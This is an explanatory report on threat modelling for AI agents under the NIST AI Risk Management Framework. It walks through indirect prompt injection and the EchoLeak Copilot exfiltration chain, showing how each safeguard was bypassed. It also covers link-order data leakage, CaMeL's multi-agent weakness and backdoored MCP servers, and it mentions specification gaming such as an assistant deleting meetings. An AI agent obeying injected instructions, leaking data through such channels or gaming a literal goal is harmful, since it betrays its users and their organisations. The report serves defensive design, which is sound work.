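# Threat Modelling for AI Agents and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

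## Threat models, AI agents and the NIST framework

A threat model is a structured account of what a system does, what can go wrong with it, what the people responsible do about that, and whether their measures are enough. Software companies have written threat models systematically since about the end of the 1990s, mostly for applications in which a programmer specified every step in advance. In an AI agent, a generative model chooses actions and carries them out through tools in pursuit of a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text. Agents answer mail, write and run code, fill in forms and place orders. They read a lot of text written by strangers while acting with the permissions of whoever they work for. Threat models for ordinary applications rarely have to cover a program that does both.

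The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF, 2023) is a voluntary guide to help organisations that build or use AI manage its risks systematically. Such an organisation has to identify what could go wrong with its agent before it can rate or reduce any risk, and security teams usually do this with a threat model.

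### Threats and risks

Security engineers use some everyday words in narrow senses. An *asset* is anything worth protecting. A company's mail system has obvious assets, such as the messages and the ability to send and receive them, and less obvious ones, such as the company's reputation as a sender (if spammers take over a server, other servers start refusing its mail). A *threat* is something that could harm an asset, such as a thief reading the director's mail, a flood of junk traffic stopping the server, or an administrator deleting the archive by mistake. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat happen, for example a login page that allows unlimited password guesses. A *control* is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a limit on guesses or a nightly backup.

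*Risk* is the word people most often confuse with threat. Risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences, and a threat specifies neither. "Somebody guesses the password and reads the mailbox" is the same threat for a trainee's account as for the finance director's, but the risk differs. Suppose each account has a one-in-fifty chance of a break-in per year, and a break-in costs the company $1,000 for the trainee's account and $500,000 for the director's. Multiplying probability by cost gives expected yearly losses of $20 and $10,000. A second login step that cuts the director's chance to one in a thousand reduces the $10,000 to $500, but the threat stays on the list.

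Multiplying probability by loss is only one way to combine them, and it hides how large the loss could be. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million both give an expected loss of $100, but most companies would treat them very differently because the second loss would put them out of business. Probability is also harder to estimate for attacks than for hazards like hailstorms, because an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again and probably tell others. Last year's frequency can therefore be a poor guide to next year's. For these reasons, many threat models rank threats only roughly, as high, medium or low.

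### Four questions and a diagram

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and later wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014), reduces the practice to four questions. The first is "What are we working on?", which the team usually answers with a drawing of the system. The answers to the second, "What can go wrong?", form the list of threats. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" For each threat, the team can remove the feature, add a control, pass the loss to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept the risk and record who accepted it. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers both the analysis and its results, including whether the drawing matches the system the programmers built and whether the controls hold up under attack. The questions aren't tied to any technique, which is probably why they have remained in use longer than several techniques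 have. A team can ask them again each time the system changes.

Most teams draw the system as a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores, and the flows of data that connect them. The team then draws *trust boundaries* on the diagram, which are lines where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees. A login form sits on a trust boundary because anyone can type into it and the code behind it can open mailboxes. Teams do most of their threat modelling at these boundaries, since a threat from outside has to cross one to reach an asset.

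The best-known aid for listing threats is STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each violates a property that a secure system should have. The team goes through each element or boundary in the diagram and considers whether each of the six threats could occur there.

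An ordinary webmail application shows how this goes. An employee opens a browser, logs in, and reads and sends messages. The diagram has two external entities, the employee's browser and the mail servers of the rest of the world. Inside are a web application and a process that exchanges mail with those outside servers, along with two data stores, one for mailboxes and one for logs. Trust boundaries run between the browser and the web application, between the company and the outside mail servers, and around the mailbox store. STRIDE then yields entries like these:

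| Threat type | Property at stake | In the webmail application | A usual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider logs in as the employee | A second login step |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a message on its way or in the store | Encryption in transit, narrow write access |
| Repudiation | Accountability | An employee denies having sent a message, and no record settles it | Logs that users cannot edit |
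| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A bug shows one user another user's mailbox | A permission check on every request |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk mail fills the store | Quotas and rate limits |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A script inside a message runs in the reader's browser with the reader's rights | A filter that strips scripts before display |

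The script in the final row arrives in a message from a stranger. A formatted message and the web page around it are both written in HTML, so a browser can treat part of the message as part of the application and run it. Engineers deal with this by using a filter that removes or neutralises anything in the message that a browser could execute, leaving only content to display. Databases have a similar remedy, in which the program sends the command and the user's input through separate channels so that the input can never become a command. Attackers do find bugs in filters, but a filter has a correct behaviour that a patch can restore.

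The filter leaves the meaning of the words intact, so a message can still claim that a supplier has changed its bank account and that the next invoice should be paid into the new one. That attack works on the employee, and threat modellers mostly leave it to staff training and payment procedures. The webmail application plays no part in the deception, since it sends mail when somebody clicks "send". Its programmers wrote every path that data can take through it, so the diagram can be complete, at least in principle.

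### The office assistant

The same employee might now have an AI agent, an office assistant that reads her mail and the files her colleagues share with her, searches the web, books meetings, and sends mail under her account. In its coverage of NIST's security work, ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, mentions a similar tool, an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows.

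The office assistant fits the official definitions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for public comment issued that January, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. Developers also call that software the *harness*. Nine months later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), kept nearly the same wording and added that agents act autonomously in service of a specified goal. The word "discretionary" is important because the model picks the next action. NIST also limited its request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which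 excludes chatbots that only answer. The office assistant qualifies because it can email a supplier, and a sent email can't be taken back.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find half an hour next week to discuss the renewal with the packaging supplier, and to send the supplier an agenda. The assistant then goes through a loop.

1. The harness builds the *context*, which is all the text and data the model has before it when it chooses its next step. At the start this holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the employee's request, and any relevant notes from *memory*, a store that persists between tasks.
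2. The harness passes the context to the model, and the model produces text. The text is either a reply to the employee or a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here the first call is a search of the mailbox for "renewal".
3. The harness reads the call and compares it with whatever rules the developer has set (does this tool exist, does mail to an outside address need the employee's approval?). If the call passes, the harness runs it with the employee's credentials.
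4. The harness adds the result to the context. In this case the result is the full text of eleven messages.
5. The harness calls the model again with the longer context. The model now looks at the calendar, opens a shared file with the contract terms, checks the supplier's opening hours on the web, books a slot and sends the agenda, one tool call per turn.
6. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The harness may also save a note for later, for example that this supplier prefers mornings.

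The model takes in text and produces text. It can affect the mailbox, or anything else, only through the harness and the harness's credentials. This helps defenders, because the harness is ordinary software in which a team can add checks, log each call, and remove permissions that the task does not need.

The problem lies in the assistant's context, which by the fifth step contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request and eleven messages, several of them from outside the company, all in one sequence. Labels mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give instructions from the developer and the user more weight than text that a tool brings back. NIST lists this "instruction hierarchy" among the newer defences. It makes the assistant less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but it doesn't give the protection that the script filter gives webmail. To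 be useful, the assistant has to process the meaning of the messages, which may include a request for action. If the supplier writes "please include last year's volumes in the agenda", the employee would presumably want the assistant to do so. An attacker can write a sentence of the same form with a harmful purpose. Security researchers call this attack, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content that it reads during a task, *indirect prompt injection*.

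The assistant's data-flow diagram has several entry points for untrusted text. Anyone who knows the employee's address can put text into her mailbox, and anyone who can publish a web page can put text into the search results. Colleagues, and sometimes outside partners, can edit the shared files. Memory holds notes from earlier tasks, so a hostile sentence can reappear days later with no sign of its origin. Data can leave through mail, meeting invitations and web search, because the search company receives the words of each query and whoever runs a page receives the request for it. In the webmail diagram, the flows from outside went to separate pieces of code, each with its own check, but in the assistant's diagram they all arrive in the context. The trust boundary that should divide the employee's words from a stranger's therefore runs through the context itself.

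The diagram also stops being complete. The model, rather than a programmer, chose the path from mailbox to calendar to contract file to web to outgoing mail for this task, and it may choose a different one tomorrow. With five tools and twenty steps, there are 5<sup>20</sup> possible orders in which to call them, about 95 trillion, not counting the different inputs each call could have. A team can still list the tools and look for combinations that should not occur in one task. The obvious example is reading confidential files and sending mail to outsiders, since each permission is reasonable alone but the two together allow confidential data to leave the company.

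The assistant also acts through the employee's account. When it sends the agenda, the supplier's mail server receives a properly authenticated message from her, and a message she never wanted would look the same. The webmail team could address the repudiation threat with a good log, but here a log that names only the account holder would record the model's choices as hers. The harness has to record which actions she requested and which the model chose while carrying them out.

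The office assistant still has the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms or computer memory management. NIST separates these from the risks that come from the model, which it divides into three groups. Two of these are adversarial attacks, either on the data a model learns from or through the data it meets in use, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody deliberately planted in the model and that a particular input triggers.

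The remaining group involves no attacker. A model that nobody has tampered with can still threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example through *specification gaming*, where it meets a goal as literally stated but in a way its user never intended. If asked to clear the conflicts from Thursday's calendar, the assistant might delete the meetings. A team using STRIDE could classify this as tampering afterwards, but the checklist would give them little reason to look for it beforehand, because its headings mostly prompt them to imagine what an adversary would try.

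### What the NIST framework contains

Congress directed the creation of the AI RMF in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST does not regulate companies, and the framework creates no legal duty by itself. NIST describes it as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use case. It is meant to help organisations manage the risks of the AI systems they design, develop, deploy or use, and make those systems more trustworthy.

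The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: safe; secure and resilient; valid and reliable; privacy-enhanced; fair; accountable and transparent; and explainable and interpretable. A security threat model mainly addresses one of these and partly addresses two or three more. If the office assistant sorted job applications in the employee's inbox and pushed older applicants to the bottom, the framework would count that as a risk, even though no one had gained unauthorised access to an asset and no control had failed. An organisation that used only its threat model to apply the AI RMF would leave much of the framework unaddressed.

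The framework covers agents, though the fit is a little awkward. NIST defines an AI system by its outputs, "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", and allows for varying levels of autonomy. A tool call is a decision that influences an environment, so the definition covers the office assistant. But the framework came out about two months after ChatGPT, and its examples are better suited to a system that advises a person than to one that sends email itself.

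The framework defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, the same combination used in the mailbox example. NIST adapted this definition from an international standard, ISO 31000, and gives no formula for the composite. The definition covers good consequences as well as bad ones. A threat model supplies the events, but someone still has to estimate how likely and how serious each one is. For an agent, the likelihood is usually harder to estimate, because the same request can lead the model to take different actions at different times.

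The second half of the document, which NIST calls the Core, organises the work under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities, staff training and dealings with suppliers across the whole organisation. *Map* establishes what a particular system is for, where it will run, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under *Measure*, the organisation uses tests and other methods to assess the risks identified under Map, and tracks them over time. Under *Manage*, it decides which risks to treat first, treats them, and prepares to respond if something still goes wrong. NIST applies Govern to every stage of the process, while organisations can apply the other three to a single system at a particular point in its life.

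Shostack's four questions match these functions fairly well. "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" belong to Map, "What are we going to do about it?" belongs to Manage, and "Did we do a good job?" falls largely under Measure. None of the questions corresponds to Govern. Asking them takes a team with enough time and authority, and Govern covers whether the organisation has such a team and whether anyone has to listen to it. This gap can matter with agents, because an employee may be able to switch on an office assistant in an afternoon without the security department knowing.

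Each function is divided into categories, and each category into *subcategories*, 72 in all. Each subcategory states an outcome. For example, MEASURE 2.7 calls for an organisation to have evaluated and documented the security and resilience of its AI system. The organisation can choose to do this by using STRIDE, hiring people to attack the system, commissioning an audit, or combining these. The AI RMF does not prescribe a threat modelling method. Both the framework and NIST's companion Playbook, which suggests actions for each subcategory, are voluntary.

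Writing a framework this way lets a hospital and a bank use the same document, and keeps a text from early 2023 usable for systems that barely existed then. But it also makes evaluations hard to compare. If one firm has specialists attack its assistant for a month and another works through a checklist for an hour, both can report that they have evaluated their assistant's security, and both reports fit the wording of the subcategory. This matters less for a webmail application, because decades of practice have largely settled what a decent evaluation looks like. Agents lack that history, and in January 2026 NIST was still asking the public how to assess the security of a particular agent system and how mature the available methods were. An organisation that wants to meet MEASURE 2.7 for an agent therefore has to rely heavily on its own judgement.

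*Profiles* are meant to narrow that freedom. A profile adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use by selecting the outcomes that matter most there and adding detail to them. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024, and a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The first deals with risks that generative models create or worsen, and the second is for operators of critical infrastructure who are considering AI. Neither is specifically for agents, though some of what they cover would apply to the office assistant.

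On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name applies to whatever US law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests commercial AI systems and issued the January request on agents, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

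The AI RMF has kept its old name. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency updated the day after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". In a notice of 20 October 2026 on *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a security controls project, NIST renamed the project and said it had not altered earlier publications.

A separate revision of the framework's content began before the order. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of these deletions concerns the framework's security outcomes. NIST describes the new version as in progress, and there is no sign of its release by December 2026, so organisations still use version 1.0.

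## Hostile text in fetched content: EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a worker's own mail, files and chats. The flaw let an attacker take confidential data out of a company by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If she later asked Copilot about a topic that the email seemed to cover, Copilot's answer could send internal data to the attacker's server.

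Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, under the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* quotes the advisory as describing "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft reported no attacks on customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, gave 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure the flaw's severity, so each company still has to estimate how likely an attack is.

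### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot's model has no built-in knowledge of a company's documents, so before it answers a question, other software searches everything the employee can read and copies the most relevant passages into the context. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Searches like this usually compare meanings rather than exact words, and they may index a long document in separate pieces. A long email that covers many ordinary office topics therefore has many chances to be retrieved. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the discoverers used an email of this kind.

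From there the data passed four safeguards:

| Stage | What happened | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | An outsider's text entered the mailbox | A classifier that looks for instructions aimed at the assistant | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Retrieval | The text joined internal documents in the context | Copilot reads only what the employee may read | She was entitled to read all of it |
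| Answer | The model wrote internal data into the web address of an image | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
| Display | The employee's browser requested the image automatically | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the outside address for the browser |

The attacker could then read the data in the server's log, as part of the requested address. Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including earlier conversation and any files the search had retrieved. Copilot normally names its sources, but the attacker's email also led Copilot not to name that email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Ravia knew of no setting that a company's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

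Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own here. It could only display an answer on a screen, and the browser sent the data. NIST's 2026 request for information is limited to systems that make lasting changes outside themselves, so it might not have covered Copilot. The office assistant from the previous section has a mail tool, so an attacker would not need the image or the relay through Teams.

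### Why an ordinary diagram misses the flaw

A conventional data-flow diagram of Copilot would look fairly reassuring. Mail from outside crosses a trust boundary into the mailbox, where a spam filter and a classifier check it. The search reads the mailbox on the employee's behalf, and the permission check passes because the employee made the request. The model receives text from the company's own search and sends its answer to the company's own web page, which then loads an image from a Microsoft address. A team using STRIDE would find a control at each boundary, and would probably treat the steps between the mailbox and the answer as internal.

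Two of the controls had ordinary bugs that programmers can fix. The link filter did not recognise every way of writing a link, and a service on the approved list fetched arbitrary addresses for strangers. But the search correctly found a relevant email, and the model acted on requests in the text it received, which is what makes it useful. The damage came from combining an outsider's request with internal documents in one context, where no component enforced a boundary between them.

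Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It resembles the confused deputy problem in older software, where someone without authority tricks a program into using its own authority for them.

A team can correct the diagram by giving the model's output the trust level of the least trusted text in its context. If the context includes a stranger's email, the output counts as text a stranger may have written, and the team has to consider what the page will do with it. Automatic image loading is then an outgoing data flow that needs its own control.

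Fixing exits one at a time has not ended the problem. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot leak that Microsoft had already closed in July 2024, which required the employee to click a link. ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to a mailbox. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might not have been able to detect it with its own monitoring. In May 2026 researchers showed that Microsoft's newer Copilot Cowork could leak files through images in messages it sent to the user's own inbox.

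### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on databases that take commands in the language SQL. Suppose a shop's website has a search box for surnames, and the program pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a database command. A visitor can type the punctuation that marks the end of the surname, then add a command of their own. A *parameterised query* prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure without reading the surname as part of it. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a surname to search for, even if it is a valid SQL command.

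In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against taking the comparison further. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation between them. A language model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. In one of the NCSC's examples, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence asking for approval. The model receives the request and the CV as one text, and no part of that text can be reserved for data.

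David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can make an attack less likely and limit its effects, but if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. SQL injection itself was known in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to safer defaults.

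The argument rests on how current models work, which could change. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), filed with NIST in March 2026, describes an experimental design that it calls promising. The design attaches a learned marker of origin to every token, so that the model's input separates a user's words from a website's. The model would still have to learn from examples to give the website's words less authority, whereas a database needs no training to treat a surname as data, not as a command.

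Filters that try to recognise hostile text also raise too many false alarms, which Li and colleagues attribute to the low base rate of attacks. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail. Out of 100,000 emails, it flags about 1,000 harmless ones along with the one attack. Staff who have to check a thousand false alarms for each attack will soon stop checking, and a filter that deletes what it flags will lose a lot of legitimate mail.

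### Three properties and the Rule of Two

Even if designers can't reliably keep hostile instructions out of the context, they can limit the harm an agent does by obeying them. Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. EchoLeak needed all three, and the office assistant has them too. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, can't give the agent instructions, or can't receive what it takes.

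Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest property to restrict. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says hostile instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers.

It is hard to block every route by which an agent can leak data. Anthropic allowed its assistant Claude to open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This stopped an attacker from having Claude write stolen data into a new address. But in July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a website could offer a link for each letter and read a name from the order in which Claude followed them. Each choice among 26 links reveals about 4.7 bits of information, so an agent can leak data without composing a message. Anthropic has since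 closed that route.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's test into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check to be in place. Property C is broader than Willison's equivalent because it includes changes such as deleting files, so the rule also addresses sabotage. An agent may change configuration during a session. For example, it may browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

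Each way of applying the rule to the office assistant has a drawback. Without A, it could read mail only from trusted senders, and an attacker could still take over a supplier's mailbox. Without B, it could not see the employee's calendar or contracts and would lose most of its usefulness. Without C, it could prepare the agenda but would need the employee's approval to send it. A company would probably choose the last option, and safety would then depend on how carefully the employee reads the drafts.

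The evidence on that is discouraging. Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid developers, in which one permission request per session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's own automatic check would have blocked 89% of the same actions, so the company has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, people in many jobs click through warnings, and Meta itself lists blind confirmation among the ways a compliant design can fail. Asking for approval rarely, and only for actions with serious consequences, might give people a better chance of noticing a dangerous request.

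### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the closest equivalent agents have to a parameterised query. It separates *control flow*, the choice and order of actions, from the data those actions handle. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which would work roughly as follows for the office assistant.

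1. A *privileged* model sees the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail, files or web pages. It writes a short program: find the supplier's latest message, extract the topics, find a free half-hour, send an agenda.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the supplier's message as a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. When the program needs someone to make sense of the message, it passes the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. This model returns the topics as another variable.
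4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call it compares those records with the company's rules, for example that text from a confidential contract may go only to people entitled to read the contract.

A hostile sentence in the supplier's message can corrupt the list of topics, but it can't add a step that opens the payroll file. It can influence which branch the program takes if the privileged model wrote a branch that depends on the message. The separation also doesn't by itself protect the values inside a legitimate step, so the fourth step matters.

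EchoLeak illustrates that last point. A Copilot built this way might have had a harmless plan to search, summarise and display. The quarantined model would still have read the attacker's email alongside internal documents, and could have written an image address containing the documents' contents into the summary. To stop the leak, the designers would have had to notice that displaying an outside image can send data out, and add a rule that treats it as sending data.

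Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, in which one agent hands parts of the job to others. With CaMeL in each agent, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs the format of every tool's output in advance. Stronger models seem better at this, though the trend was not perfectly regular.

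On less predictable work, CaMeL can fail to complete any tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on one benchmark but let only 31.0% of legitimate runs succeed. For three agents that handled code repositories, daily errands and shopping, no legitimate runs succeeded, because the planner could not turn the tasks into a complete plan. Planning is also difficult when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to provide for windows and error messages that might appear. The plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches each, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's usual office-style tasks. CaMeL is therefore much better suited to jobs like paying invoices from a fixed list than to open-ended requests like "sort out my trip".

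Its guarantee also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each of which ran CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, a coordinator had them summarised, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The coordinator pasted the summary into its instruction to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole text as a trusted request. A hostile entry in the database could therefore make the third agent send the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague. The researchers proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with an untrusted data source has this weakness, even if every agent in it is secure on its own.

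Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does. It lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average and stopped the few attacks that had still got through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar but more formal system. Its designers found additional weaknesses in CaMeL's defences, as well as classes of task that work only if someone deliberately loosens the rules.

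### Whether training can be enough

Developers would much prefer a model that ignores hostile text, since it would need no restricted plans and fewer approvals. Recent models are much closer to this. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attempt even without CaMeL. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent in July 2026. With the automatic check switched on, all 720 of the firm's attempts on Anthropic's newer models failed. One Anthropic employee suggested the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

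Such results are good evidence that casual attacks now mostly fail, but weaker evidence about determined attackers. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, which is unlikely with 72 scenarios, a true success rate of 0.4% would be compatible with seeing no successes. At that rate, an attacker who sent a working variant to 10,000 mailboxes could expect about 40 successes. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's clean record as general robustness, because in a large trial, attackers who adapted to a model had some success against every leading model. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. He also doubts that any automatic check could catch a software package whose instructions look like a normal set-up step and whose code steals the data when it runs.

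In a filing for the AI search company Perplexity, Li and colleagues give a structural reason for doubt, which is that a model only learns to respect the labels that mark the source of each text, and nothing in its architecture enforces them. Li and colleagues therefore argue for at least one *deterministic* layer, meaning conventional code that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model produces. Examples are a list of permitted tools, a cap on the number of payments per hour, and a check on the form of each tool call before it runs.

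Anthropic's position is closer to this than its marketing suggests. In its own filing to NIST that month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that no model will ever be perfectly robust and that security designs relying on perfect behaviour will eventually fail. It trains its models to resist injection and also advises companies to ask how much damage a compromised agent could do. The remaining disagreement is about how much freedom a well-trained model should have, which depends on the stakes. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable in an agent that sorts newsletters but is plainly too high in one that can pay invoices.

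Deterministic limits also fail. EchoLeak got past a list of approved sites, the kind of control that Li and colleagues recommend. In 2025 researchers took data out of Salesforce's agent through an approved web domain that had expired, which let them register it themselves. In January 2026 others got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork through the company's own file service, which was on the approved list and open to anyone with an account. In each case, though, engineers could find the faulty entry or rule and test the correction. When a cleverly worded email manipulates a model, the developer can train the model on similar emails but has no comparable way to show that an attack with new wording will fail.

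For the office assistant, this is a reason to put the firm limits where a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to reverse. The harness could let it search, draft and email colleagues without approval, but block outside images from loading in its answers. Email to anyone else, such as the packaging supplier, would need the employee's approval. She could still approve a draft that contains a false bank account number.

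## Tools run by others: Model Context Protocol servers

The harness can ask the employee to approve the office assistant's email to a supplier before it is sent, but this only helps if the mail tool sends the message she approved. Outsiders write or run many of the tools that agents use. Agents usually connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and later donated to the Linux Foundation. The project's July 2026 release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

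### How a tool gets into the context

MCP has three parts. The *host* is the application a person uses, here the office assistant with its harness. A *client* is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server. A *server* is a program that offers tools. People usually install servers on their own computers (Willison, 2025), but companies also run servers on company machines and let customers connect over the internet.

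Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client first requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, usually a plain-language description, and the expected inputs. The host puts this text into the model's context. The assistant then runs its usual loop, except that the client passes each tool call to the server, which runs its own code and returns the result.

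A third-party tool is both code that runs and text that the model reads. Anthropic made this point in its filing to NIST, adding that traditional supply-chain frameworks do not account for the text. A company that adopts an ordinary software library can check who published it, scan it for malware, look for known flaws, and confirm that the downloaded file matches the published one. A tool description containing a harmful instruction could pass all these checks, because to a computer it is only text.

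### A copied mail tool and a breached web host

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in use did its damage through its code alone. Postmark, which sends email for other companies' applications, offered its own MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer using the name "phanpak" copied that code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address. Postmark confirmed the backdoor and said that it had no connection with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm.

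According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), phanpak uploaded the package on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September, so the clean history lasted about two days. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, stresses that 15 clean versions came first and describes a tool that can be legitimate "for months", but the dates don't support a long build-up in this case.

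The scale is also uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, which it admits is a guess. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that 10 to 50 emails a day came from each of the resulting 300 organisations. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this does not remove copies that people have already installed.

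If the office assistant had used this tool, the approval rule would not have helped. The model would have written a call with the supplier as the only recipient, the employee would have approved it, and the harness would have logged it. The server would then have added the extra recipient. Only a record made after that step, such as Postmark's own log of sent mail, would have shown the copy.

A server's code can also do harm before there is any tool call to approve. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched malware as soon as an agent started them. One of the malicious programs hijacked the clipboard. Its operators' 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026).

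A breach with more confirmed victims involved a genuine server. Mittwald, a German web host, ran an MCP server that let customers manage their websites with an AI assistant. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the server, went undetected for eight days and compromised 56 customer projects. From 27 October 2026 they could read session tokens, the credentials that keep a customer logged in. Each token opened every project that customer could reach, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026). Mittwald believes the attackers used AI because some of their steps were only seconds apart, but ordinary scripts are that fast too.

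On 13 November, Mittwald had still not disclosed what the flaw was, and its MCP server was still offline, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*. Customers who had checked the server's publisher would have found the company they expected. An honest operator may still lose control of its tool, so a threat model has to cover attacks on the operator as well as by it.

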